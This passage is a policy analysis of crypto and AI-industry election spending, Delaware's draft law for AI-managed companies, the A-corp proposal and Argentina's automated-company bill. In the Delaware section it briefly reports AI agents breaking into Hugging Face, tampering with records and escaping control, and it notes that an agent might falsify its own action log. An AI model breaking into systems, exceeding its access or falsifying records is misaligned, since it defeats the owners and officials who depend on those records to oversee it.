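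Holders could lose money too, because a token becomes hard to sell if exchanges stop listing it. But most holders had far less at stake than the companies. Four of the eight companies that had given to crypto election committees by mid-2024 had settled SEC charges or were still facing them, according to Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United*. One of them, Ripple, was reportedly facing penalties of nearly $2 billion. If political spending cut the chance of paying that sum by five percentage points (an invented figure), it would save Ripple an average of $100 million, so a $50 million donation would be a good investment.

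The industry had little influence at first. When lawmakers held the first bipartisan roundtable on crypto in 2018, they could not get a room in the House or Senate office buildings and met in the Library of Congress instead.

### Who paid for Fairshake

Fairshake is a *super PAC*, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. It registered in March 2023 and gives much of its money to two affiliates. Defend American Jobs backs Republicans, and Protect Progress backs Democrats. Fairshake itself raised $162 million for the 2024 elections, according to Citation Needed's *Follow the Crypto 2024*. Coinbase and its staff gave $46.5 million of that.

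The donors started on the next election almost at once. Coinbase gave another $23 million on 20 December 2024, less than seven weeks after the vote. Citation Needed's *FairShake*, a tracker built on campaign-finance records, puts the network's new money for 2026 at $147.1 million:

| Donor | Given for 2026 | Share of the network's new money |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | $64.3 million | 44% |
| Ripple | $48.5 million | 33% |
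| Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz | $24 million | 16% |
| Everyone else, and other income | about $10 million | 7% |

Ordinary holders paid for almost none of this. Fairshake began 2026 with $191.0 million in the bank, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in June. Over the next five months it received $2.73 million, all but $380 of it bank interest.

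The crypto industry is close to what Olson called a privileged group, in which one member gains enough from a shared benefit to pay its full cost alone. The crypto market grew from about $1 trillion in 2023 to $2.75 trillion in October 2026. If friendlier rules caused 1% of this rise, or $17.5 billion, a company that received 3% of that gain would make $525 million, enough to cover everything the industry spent on both elections. Millions of small holders would share the rest and could leave the campaign to the companies.

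### How Fairshake chose its races

In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $133 million on races, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. CNA's figure of $196 million may include running costs or transfers between committees. They spent over $40 million in Ohio to help the Republican Bernie Moreno, who beat Sherrod Brown, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee and one of the industry's best-known critics. They spent another $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Democratic Senate primary. They also spent about $10 million each supporting two Democrats who won Senate seats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona.

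The strategists whom Reuters interviewed for CNA's October report said the industry looks for candidates who already have a chance of winning and could be useful in Congress. The industry wants a long relationship with the politician and does not try to convert voters to cryptocurrency, so its advertisements barely mention it. A 2026 advertisement attacking Brown accused him of voting to raise gas taxes.

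By late November 2026 Citation Needed had counted $154.5 million of spending by the network across 89 races. At least $108 million, or 70%, supported Republicans or attacked their opponents in Ohio and Nebraska. Five of the largest campaigns went as follows:

| Race | What the network spent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | $56.6 million for Jon Husted and against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
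| Nebraska, Senate | $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |
| Illinois, Senate | $10 million against Juliana Stratton | Stratton won the Democratic nomination |
| Kentucky, Senate | $7.2 million for Andy Barr | Barr won |
| Maryland, House primary | $5.3 million for Adrian Boafo | Boafo won |

The day after the election of 3 November, Fairshake had won 29 of the 34 races that it had spent on and that news organisations had called. A group could match that record by backing likely winners. If 30 of the candidates had a 95% chance of winning without help and the other four had an even chance, Fairshake would expect to win 30 or 31 races even if its advertisements had no effect. It did worse among the six House candidates on whom it spent at least $1 million, three of whom had won by then.

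Ohio is the most interesting case because the industry opposed the same candidate, Brown, in two elections. In 2024 he lost by 50.2% to 46.4%. In 2026 the industry spent about $64 million against him, up from $40 million, and he won by 49.7% to 45.5% with nearly all the votes counted, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). He faced different opponents in very different years, and he might have won by more without the advertisements. But the eight-point swing in the margin suggests that the national mood mattered more than the money, and it raises some doubt about how much the money contributed to his defeat in 2024.

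The money may still have influenced what Brown said. During the campaign he told the New York Times that crypto "has a part, a role, in our economy", a softer position than he used to take. A politician who has seen the industry spend $40 million on a colleague's opponent might avoid the subject altogether, which wouldn't show up in a count of races won.

### Stand With Crypto

In 2023 Coinbase also created Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, to represent people who own cryptocurrency. It grades politicians on their votes and statements. By October 2026 it was giving 332 members of Congress an "A", up from 96 when it started.

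Sign-up numbers are a poor guide to how many active members such a group has, because anyone can join on a website in a minute, perhaps after a prompt from an exchange they already use, and do nothing more. Better measures would be how many members write to a legislator, attend a meeting or give money. In 2024 Coinbase set up a political committee under the same name to collect donations from its customers and others. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's election spending, reported the committee's claim to have raised over $87 million. That claim is weak evidence of what customers gave, because Coinbase and people connected with it had by then put almost $27 million into that cycle's elections.

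The $380 that Fairshake received from the public is a poor measure of support, because the group does not depend on small donors and holders who wanted to help might have given to Stand With Crypto instead. Some holders probably vote on the issue. But a company funded the effort to organise them, and their numbers made the company's requests look like a popular cause. In Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, the holders played the part of the Baptists, although they also had money at stake.

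### What Washington changed

The SEC changed first, by relaxing enforcement while the law stayed the same. Within weeks of President Trump taking office in January 2025, the commission dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase. Its new chair, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry.

The GENIUS Act sets federal rules for companies that issue *stablecoins*, tokens meant to keep the same value as a currency such as the dollar. It failed its first Senate vote on 8 May 2025. Democrats wanted consumer protections, limits on "Big Tech" issuers, and a clause to stop government officials from profiting from stablecoins, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Stablecoin legislation hits roadblock in Senate* (2025). The bill later passed with support from both parties, and Trump signed it on 18 July.

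The industry cared more about the Clarity Act, which would divide oversight of tokens between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), with the CFTC doing most of it. According to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), critics saw the choice of the much smaller CFTC as a way for the industry to escape scrutiny, which it denied. Transparency International's Gary Kalman also objected that the bill would stop states from passing tougher laws.

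The House passed the Clarity Act 294 to 134 in July 2025, but the Senate's vote to take it up on 15 September 2026 was 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed. WYSO reports that all Democrats voted no, which would include Slotkin and Gallego, whose campaigns the industry had supported two years earlier. Four Republicans also voted no. After the vote, Fairshake backed only Republicans in Senate races.

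Banks and crypto companies had fought over whether stablecoin holders could earn rewards, but The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026) reports that the "final straw" was Trump's own crypto fortune. Reuters estimates that his family made around $2.3 billion from crypto ventures between mid-2024 and April 2026. Like the nineteenth-century husbands who sat in legislatures, he stood to gain from the bill and had a direct say in it. He was far easier to notice than they were, and Democrats said they would not pass a bill that enriched him. A lobby for AI economic rights could have the same trouble if its best-known beneficiary were a billionaire or a politician.

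The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Moreno, now its chief sponsor in the Senate, put its chance of passing before then at "zero", according to the Turkish news report *ABD'nin kripto yasası için gözler o tarihe çevrildi*. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Two of their House members said on 1 December that they could agree on a new version with stronger ethics rules, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026). The investment bank TD Cowen thinks progress is unlikely for two years, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026).

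Meanwhile, the SEC and CFTC are writing much of the policy themselves. Barr, the senator-elect from Kentucky, wants them to use the failed bill as a "blueprint", according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026). Moreno thinks they could achieve about 80% of what the bill would have done. But opponents can challenge agency rules in court, and a later president can appoint people who reverse them, so the companies have a reason to keep spending even while regulators treat them well.

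### How much did the money buy?

The change of president probably explains most of the SEC's shift. A Biden appointee would have had little reason to drop the cases, regardless of how many members of Congress Fairshake had helped elect. Trump had promised the industry friendlier treatment, and his family was making money from crypto.

The money is more likely to have influenced Congress. The clearest case is Moreno, who was the main beneficiary of crypto spending in 2024 and then became the Clarity Act's chief Senate sponsor. Without the advertisements, Brown might have kept his seat and voted against the bill. But Moreno won by nearly four points in a good year for Republicans, so he may not have needed the help.

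Some of the support was also genuine. In the House, 78 Democrats voted for the Clarity Act, far more than Fairshake could have elected. Some may have feared that Fairshake would spend against them, but others may have agreed with Coinbase's argument that even people who dislike crypto should want rules for it. In the Senate, the companies had the same money and much the same arguments, but they lost the support of every Democrat over the president's finances.

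A proper test of Fairshake's influence would compare similar members of Congress before and after it supported or threatened them. Counting how often its candidates vote for crypto bills would exaggerate that influence, because it chooses candidates who already agree with it.

### Would holders of agent tokens join this lobby?

Like everyone else in crypto, holders of tokens tied to AI agents want exchanges to list their tokens and do not want a court to declare the sale illegal. A law like the Clarity Act could help them with both, even if they never donate to Fairshake.

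That law, however, concerns the tokens that people buy, and it would not let an AI agent own anything, even the property it controls. A person who trades GOAT, for example, could profit from clearer rules for exchanges even if Truth Terminal never gained any legal rights.

Virtuals Protocol is one of the larger platforms for such tokens. People can use it to launch an AI agent along with a token, which trades against the platform's own currency, VIRTUAL. On platforms of this kind, a token may give its holder a vote on how the agent develops. Holders may also benefit indirectly from the agent's income if it funds *buybacks*, which are purchases of the agent's tokens that support their price. Neither the vote nor the buybacks make the holder a shareholder with rights that a court would automatically enforce.

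Holders whose tokens depend on buybacks have more reason than GOAT holders to care about the agent's legal position. If a customer refuses to pay for the agent's work, the agent cannot sue, and there is less money for buybacks. But an ordinary company could sign the contracts and sue on the agent's behalf, so these holders don't need the AI itself to be able to go to court.

The platforms are more likely to lobby than the holders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people trade $2 billion of agent tokens on a platform each year and the platform takes a 1% fee, or $20 million. If a new law raised trading by 10%, the platform would earn another $2 million a year. It could pay for a $500,000 campaign by itself and recover the cost in three months. If the same $2 million were split equally among 20,000 token holders, each would get $100, and none would pay for the campaign.

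Some funders of the crypto lobby already have an interest in AI agents. Coinbase developed Base, the blockchain on which Virtuals first launched its agents, and Coinbase's chief executive offered a wallet to the AI bot Truth Terminal. Andreessen, who helps fund Fairshake, gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. These funders could bring money and experienced lobbyists to a campaign for AI agents without having to organise anyone first.

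Their likely demands are less clear. Coinbase could earn fees from AI agents that make payments, and for that it mainly needs banks and regulators to accept accounts that software operates for a customer, who still owns the money. A comment letter asking regulators to allow such accounts would show that the industry had taken up AI agents as a cause, but it would not be a request for AI economic rights. A request to let an agent hold an account with no human owner would be much stronger evidence of lobbying for those rights.

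Another part of the crypto agenda might be more useful to sponsors. Barr wants to protect the industry's software developers from liability. Depending on its wording, such a law might also protect someone who writes the code for an AI agent's wallet. That would give a sponsor some of the protection it wants without changing the ownership limit.

### Leading the Future

Investors in AI companies have copied Fairshake's method. Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Like Fairshake, it has one affiliate for Republicans, American Mission, and one for Democrats, Think Big. It had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that four people gave over 99% of it. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5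 million.

In April the network said it had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed later counted $80.8 million in its committees' reports. Some of the difference may be pledges, and some may have gone to the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed for Congress won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of them were in safe seats, so this record, like Fairshake's, is weak evidence of influence. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reported that the group concentrated on primaries, where it thought advertising was more effective. Its best-known success came in June, when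 Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in which the group spent $8 million against him.

That victory also led to a loss of funding. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, and another large donor, Ron Conway, said he would give no more. Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent over $63 million on the midterms. Crypto firms never faced an opponent that well funded from within their own industry.

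The AI lobby also has less public support to draw on. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

None of this was a campaign for AI systems to own property, and the donors may well have reasons to oppose one. An investor in an AI company profits because the company owns the system and keeps what it earns. Suppose a company's agents bring in $10 million a year. If the agents could keep 20% of their earnings, the company would lose $2 million. To break even, it would need the agents to work well enough under the new arrangement to raise total earnings to $12.5 million. Investors would want good evidence that this would happen before they supported the change. Like the husbands in Geddes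 and Lueck's account, they start out owning everything but might gain from sharing.

### Would federal preemption remove the personhood bans?

Leading the Future wants Congress to replace what its supporters call a patchwork of state laws with one national policy on AI, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. This would require *federal preemption*. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also specify which kinds of state law it intends to displace. Whether state bans on AI personhood would survive depends on the wording Congress chose.

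A federal law that stopped states from regulating how companies develop or use AI models would probably leave the existing bans in place. Tennessee's act defines "person" in the state code and does not restrict what AI companies build or sell. Ohio's bill would be easier to challenge because its ban on AI managers restricts how companies use AI. A broader federal law might displace any state law "relating to" AI, which could plausibly cover all of these measures.

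Neither the broader law nor a repeal of Tennessee's act would give an AI system any property. But the broader law would again leave state judges free to recognise an AI system as a legal person, and another state could not use a ban to stop them. If the national policy were instead that AI systems are not legal persons, preemption would turn four state bans into one for the whole country, and no state could experiment with AI ownership.

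The donors want preemption mainly to override state safety laws such as the one Bores wrote, which cost AI companies money. They could concede on personhood to win votes for the rest, since a preemption bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Clarity Act got only 49, even though crypto's main election network had spent about $133 million on the 2024 races.

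## Delaware's proposed company managed by an AI agent

Delaware officials have drafted a law that would let an AI agent run a company. Nobody has shown that any company or lobby asked for it, whereas crypto companies campaigned openly for the laws they wanted.

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create a legal form called the *artificial intelligence company* (AIC) and allow it only within a temporary test programme. The AI agent would own nothing itself, but the company it ran could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The bill would therefore relax limits on AI economic activity through a new legal form.

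### One owner and an AI manager

An AIC has a manager and a member. The manager is an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes its own decisions and acts on them "without routine human supervision or intervention". The member, which can be a human or a Delaware business, is the company's only owner and receives its profits.

The member keeps control of nearly everything important and can retrain the agent, take out surplus money or dissolve the company whenever it likes. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but one section of the draft allows only the member to start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. Under that section, if a customer cheated the AIC, the agent would have to persuade the member to sue. This arrangement falls far short of the secure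 property that Salib and Goldstein wanted for AI systems.

The one-owner rule also prevents token holders, like those around Truth Terminal, from jointly owning an AIC. The single member can sell its interest only as a whole, and one AIC cannot own another. If the member is a corporation, investors could still buy shares in it.

It is unclear how much of this is new. John Nay, who runs the legal software company Norm Ai, argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that the laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI agent from operating a company alone. But in 2025, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an agent probably could not start a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. For a business that already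 uses agents, the AIC might mainly remove this legal uncertainty.

### Getting into the test programme, and out of it

The programme is a *regulatory sandbox*, which lets selected firms try something under supervision while the state waives some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members would decide which firms to admit. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two other members, and the governor would appoint four. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would hold the remaining seats.

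Only organisations formed in Delaware could apply during the test, so a human could not be a member directly. Applicants would have to describe the risks to customers and outsiders, prove that the AIC had enough capital, and swear that they could shut the agent down. They would also have to list the state rules they wanted to be exempt from. The agency responsible for a rule could refuse the exemption, and criminal and consumer-protection law would always apply. Spotlight Delaware asked two members of the subcommittee behind the draft which exemptions firms might want, and neither could predict them.

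An admitted AIC could deal only with other organisations, not with individual consumers. Before doing business it would have to disclose:

- who its owner is, and that the owner has a liability shield
- that Delaware does not endorse it
- when the test will end
- how to complain to the state.

The agent would have to document every action in a signed record, and the owner would have to keep the records for at least two years after leaving the programme. State officials could inspect them, but the public could not. State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, has said that an attorney would review the records. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) also describes limits built into the agent, which it would have to check before acting. The June draft requires neither the attorney's review nor the built-in limits, though the committee could add them by rule.

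The Secretary of State could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to believe that it was breaking the law, acting outside its approved purpose or harming the state or its residents. The participant could appeal to the committee but not to a court.

Banking is the only business the draft excludes. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reported an exclusion covering all financial services, but also named financial technology as a field the subcommittee hoped to attract. Each test could last up to 24 months. The programme would close 30 months after it started, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

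### Who pays for $400,000 of damage

Suppose a Delaware software firm sets up an AIC with $50,000 in cash to manage other companies' databases. The agent deletes a customer's records, and a court finds the AIC liable for $400,000. The AIC has no insurance and no other debts, so it pays $50,000. Whether the software firm owes the other $350,000 depends on how a court reads the draft.

One section makes an AIC's debts "solely" its own and provides that the member is not liable for them merely because it is the member. On that reading, the customer loses $350,000.

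Other sections of the Delaware House of Representatives draft suggest that the member would have to cover the AIC's debts. The member must add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor can enforce this duty. Adequate capital means assets worth more than the AIC's debts plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. If the minimum is $20,000 (an invented figure), an AIC that owes $400,000 needs just over $420,000. This one has $50,000, so the software firm would have to put in just over $370,000, and the customer could recover everything. The liability shield would then not protect the firm when the AIC can't pay its debts, which is the situation the shield was meant for.

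John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who wrote most of the bill, probably did not intend that, since he told Spotlight Delaware that the shield was the reason for a company to take part. A court might decide that the duty covers ordinary running costs but not large damages claims. The firm might also dissolve the AIC at once and argue that its duty had ended. Legislators could settle the matter by adding a sentence on whether the member must top up the AIC to pay for harm it has already caused.

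The shield is weaker or absent in some other cases:

- *The AIC had too little capital when the damage happened.* The member then loses its special protection against a claim that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent. The customer would still have to prove that claim.
- *The member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law.* "Wilful" includes violations that the member should have known about.
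- *The member let the AIC do business outside its stated purpose.* This applies if the member knew or should have known.
- *The member did something wrong itself.* If the software firm carelessly gave the agent permission to delete the backups, the customer could sue it under ordinary law.

The first of these may cause the most argument, because an AIC must also have "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged". The customer could say that $50,000 was never sufficient for an agent able to do eight times as much damage. Even a customer who wins may collect little if the member is itself a company with few assets. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised when they apply, but they may have little money left by the time something goes wrong.

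### The state, its lawyers and Norm Ai

Delaware's government has the clearest financial interest in the AIC. More than 2 million companies have their legal home in the state, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. At a June 2026 meeting, Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of company "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. The state also has existing income to protect, because Texas and Nevada have been persuading well-known companies to leave.

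The test programme would earn very little. Application fees could do no more than cover its costs, and each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so a hundred of them would bring in $100,000 a year. Even 20,000 would bring in $20 million, or 1% of what Delaware already collects from companies. To earn substantial revenue, the state would need the AIC to become permanent and popular, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move it from the sandbox into ordinary law if the test goes well. New Jersey also wanted revenue when it let corporations own each other's shares, but it had trusts ready to pay for that right.

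Delaware's lawyers would also benefit. Zeberkiewicz works for Richards, Layton & Finger, a Wilmington firm that could expect to advise AICs and their owners. Disputes with an AIC's customers would go exclusively to Delaware's Court of Chancery, bringing local lawyers more work. The firm told WHYY, for *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*, that its lawyers had helped write the state's business laws for generations and that the legislature makes the decisions.

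A less noticeable clause would help *registered agents*, businesses that receive legal papers for companies. Every AIC would need a registered agent that already served more than 50 other entities. This may keep out disreputable agents, but it would also protect established ones from new competitors. Stigler expected industries to seek such control over entry, though there is no evidence that registered agents asked for it here.

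Norm Ai's interest is easier to see. The company sells software agents that check whether a client's work complies with regulations, as its *Building Regulatory AI Agents* explains, and investors valued it at $1.2 billion in 2026. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez announced the AIC together in July and wrote that a "public-private partnership led by Norm Ai" was developing the framework for industry. Norm Ai would probably gain most from a law that allows AI-run companies and makes them prove they are following rules, much as the nominee in the earlier invented example would have done best with a licence. If the law didn't allow such companies, Norm Ai would have none to check, and if it allowed them without regulating them, they would have less reason to pay for checks.

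Norm Ai's influence on the draft is unknown. Nay does not sit on the subcommittee that produced it, and Delaware Public Media found only a $10,000 payment to his company for consulting, in September 2026. State officials would not tell WHYY, for its article *'Not putting brakes on'*, whether they were paying Norm Ai or what agreements they had with it. Two members of the subcommittee, including its chair, Patrick Callahan, are partners in an AI consulting business. People who understand AI well enough to write such rules often have a business in it, but the public would trust them more easily if the state disclosed more.

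In an April 2026 post, the billionaire investor Mark Cuban urged governors who wanted more revenue to let people form companies using an AI agent and stablecoins, and predicted, "First to market makes a killing", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox project. The project predates Cuban's post, since Meyer had signed the resolution that launched it in July 2025.

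Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the bill. The state's own publicity suggests that it was still looking for interested companies, though one could have made a private request. In the state's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, Patibanda-Sanchez told AI developers that "Delaware is where you want to be". A year later, she and Nay invited agent-building companies to help develop the framework.

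AI companies may have had little reason to ask, since they can already use agents inside an ordinary company. An AIC could even be riskier for its owner than an LLC if a court enforced the duty to add capital, since LLC owners usually do not have to put in more money when the company runs short.

### Would AI companies be more answerable?

Supporters argue that AI agents already do business and that the law should make it easy to find out who is responsible for them. Callahan told his committee that Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. An AIC would have a registered name, some cash and an address for serving legal papers. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say this makes an autonomous system "legible to law", and warn that the activity will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Argentina, for example, has a bill for automated companies.

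The draft would also make some lawsuits easier to win. Courts often ask what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to answer when no human made the decision. Under the draft, an AIC is presumed to know any fact its agent holds or can work out, and the agent is presumed to intend the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions.

These features would help most when an agent has no obvious owner. But people who use anonymous agents to hide their identity are the least likely to apply to a programme that requires their names and records. When a known company uses an agent directly, a victim can often sue that company and reach all its assets. If the company moved that work into an AIC, the victim might get better records but recover less money. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing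 liability". Patibanda-Sanchez responded to such criticism by saying the state was trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it.

State Representative Frank Burns, a Democrat, thinks the shield would "encourage riskier models to be used". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the database agent has a 2% chance each year of causing the $400,000 loss, and a $5,000 yearly safety check would remove the risk. A fully liable firm has an expected loss of $8,000 a year, so it buys the check. An owner who can lose only the $50,000 in the AIC has an expected loss of $1,000 a year, so the owner skips the check and leaves other people to bear the rest of any loss.

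Customers could partly protect themselves, because the AIC must tell them about the shield and they could then ask for a lower price or a guarantee from the owner. Outsiders get no such warning. A stranger whose computer the agent accessed and damaged would never have agreed to deal with a company that had only $50,000. Compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the parent company would solve much of this problem, and Fasken lists both among the critics' questions. An insurer would charge more for a riskier agent, which would give the owner a reason to buy the safety check again.

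Human managers have reasons besides money to be careful, because they can lose their jobs or reputations, and some go to prison. An AI agent has none of these worries, so the draft relies heavily on the agent's owner and state officials to watch it. Their main evidence would be a log that the agent writes. In July 2026, after Delaware published the draft, a group of AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and later reports described agents tampering with records. An agent that caused damage might therefore also falsify the evidence of it.

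Callahan answered that those incidents involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is fair, but Delaware's rules rely on technical controls, since every applicant must swear that it can shut its agent down.

### The A-corp

The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a similar company in *How to Count AIs*, but for a different reason: AI agents are hard to tell apart. They imagine a user who asks an AI to speed up his home internet. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems, and one of these agents connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the connection.

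The proposed solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, which its human owners give to an AI manager. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AIs. A contract or payment counts as the A-corp's own only if it carries the certificate, so every valid action can be traced to the A-corp and its owners.

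Arbel and colleagues also expect the A-corp to influence AI systems directly, since the systems would hold their money and computing power through it. An AI manager that let a careless or disloyal agent use the certificate could lose resources it needed. Over time, the surviving A-corps would be those whose AIs worked towards the same goals. A court could deter these A-corps with fines.

The owners of an A-corp must be identifiable humans, whereas only organisations could own an AIC during Delaware's test. Both give their owners a business that can earn money without constant attention. But an AIC owner's protection depends largely on how much capital the company has, while A-corp owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. In the database example, the judge would ask whether the A-corp's owners should have bought the $5,000 safety check. That gives them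 a better reason to buy it, but also makes them less certain about what they might owe.

If an A-corp's owners could withdraw its surplus money or close it, as an AIC's member can, its AI manager would have less to protect. Stronger rights for the manager would help, but they would reduce what the human owners gain from the company and might make them less willing to support it.

Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption will not be enough and consider making A-corps compulsory. A requirement would cover the anonymous agents that Delaware's voluntary programme is likely to miss. It could also create opponents, since businesses that now use agents without a special company would have to pay to set one up.

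### Before the 2027 session

Delaware's legislature has not yet considered the draft. Griffith told Delaware Public Media in late October 2026 that the subcommittee had finished its work, but that the full AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. At the end of November, Fasken still expected the draft to wait until the session that begins in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber.

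Support has weakened among the legislators closest to the project. State Senator Stephanie Hansen, who serves on the AI Commission, said in 2025 that the sandbox would put Delaware ahead of other states. In September 2026, after the reports of agents escaping control, she said the situation "gives me a lot of pause".

On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, with hidden interests using the state's rules to keep out competitors. He asked Meyer to provide, by 9 November, all documents and communications about the plan since January 2025, including conversations with consultants. The documents could show whether anyone lobbied for the bill. Meyer answered publicly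 that the letter had come five days before an election and that the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down. There seems to be no public report of a fuller reply, and Comer will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the House on 3 January.

Burns thinks a bigger danger for Delaware is that Congress might take over corporate law from the states. If the AIC made Delaware one percentage point more likely to lose its $2 billion a year, the expected cost would be $20 million a year, as much as 20,000 AICs would pay in annual tax.

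## Argentina's bill for automated companies

In June 2026, Argentina's government sent the Senate a bill for companies that need no employees. President Javier Milei announced the idea in the *Financial Times*, describing a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders would be optional. Several legal experts told Reuters that Argentina would be the first country to create a legal category for companies run by AI.

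The bill is much more cautious than Milei's version, which would have come close to giving AIs full economic rights because a company with no human owner could keep everything it earned.

### Article 14

The bill would replace Argentina's 1972 companies law. One of its 277 articles, Article 14, covers automated companies, which do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no staff for their ordinary operations. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reports that such a company must state in its bylaws that it operates this way and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

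The automated company is an existing type of company with a new label. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, told senators that it was a subtype of the *sociedad anónima*, Argentina's ordinary joint-stock company, with all the same duties and restrictions. The text quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* is broader, covering a company "of any of the types" in the bill. On either reading, Article 14 changes who does the work but keeps the shareholders.

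Reports differ on whether the bill as filed required a human manager. Corporate lawyers told Reuters that it did, and that administrators who let an AI system make decisions would still have to supervise the results. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* described the bill as allowing companies with no human involvement. The lawyers are probably right, because although Article 14 doesn't mention humans, it deals only with the company's operations and leaves its management to the general rules.

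Article 14's only liability rule is that the company answers with its own assets for damage its AI agents cause. If the agent in the Delaware example had done its $400,000 of damage while working for an Argentine automated company with $50,000 in assets, the customer would get $50,000 from the company. To recover the rest, he would probably have to show that an administrator had failed to supervise the agent properly.

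### Companies run by token holders

The bill would also create a legal form for DAOs (blockchain-run organisations), as Utah has done. Members could hold their shares as tokens, and a program could distribute the profits. A company that merely keeps its records on a blockchain would not qualify.

This may be worth more to token holders than Article 14. Buyers of GOAT have no claim on Truth Terminal's assets, and the AIC could have only one owner. An Argentine DAO could have many owners, each with a legally recognised share. If an AI agent ran the DAO's business, its token holders would have roughly the secure claims that the hundred investors wanted in the earlier hypothetical.

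In return, the bill would require DAOs to identify all their members and ultimate owners, according to Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the agency that registers companies in Buenos Aires (Infobae, *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades*, 2026). The drafters worked on these rules with the government's financial intelligence unit. Each DAO would also need at least one human as its legal representative.

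Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of the group Bitcoin Argentina, thought the bill was well intentioned but doubted that people in the blockchain world would use it. A spokesperson for the presidency answered that anonymous DAOs could keep operating outside the scheme, without its legal benefits. Because of that option, their holders have little reason to campaign for or against the bill.

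Ramírez defended DAOs by saying that their programs are amoral and will not commit a crime unless somebody programs them to. This fairly describes fixed rules that a developer writes line by line, but it is less reassuring about an AI agent, whose behaviour comes largely from training and can surprise its developers.

### Where the idea came from

Emiliano Kargieman, the Argentine founder of the satellite company Satellogic, proposed companies of this kind in a paper before Sturzenegger took up the idea. His proposal included safeguards that the bill left out. He still spoke in favor of the bill at a Senate hearing in August, so he apparently preferred a law with fewer safeguards to no law.

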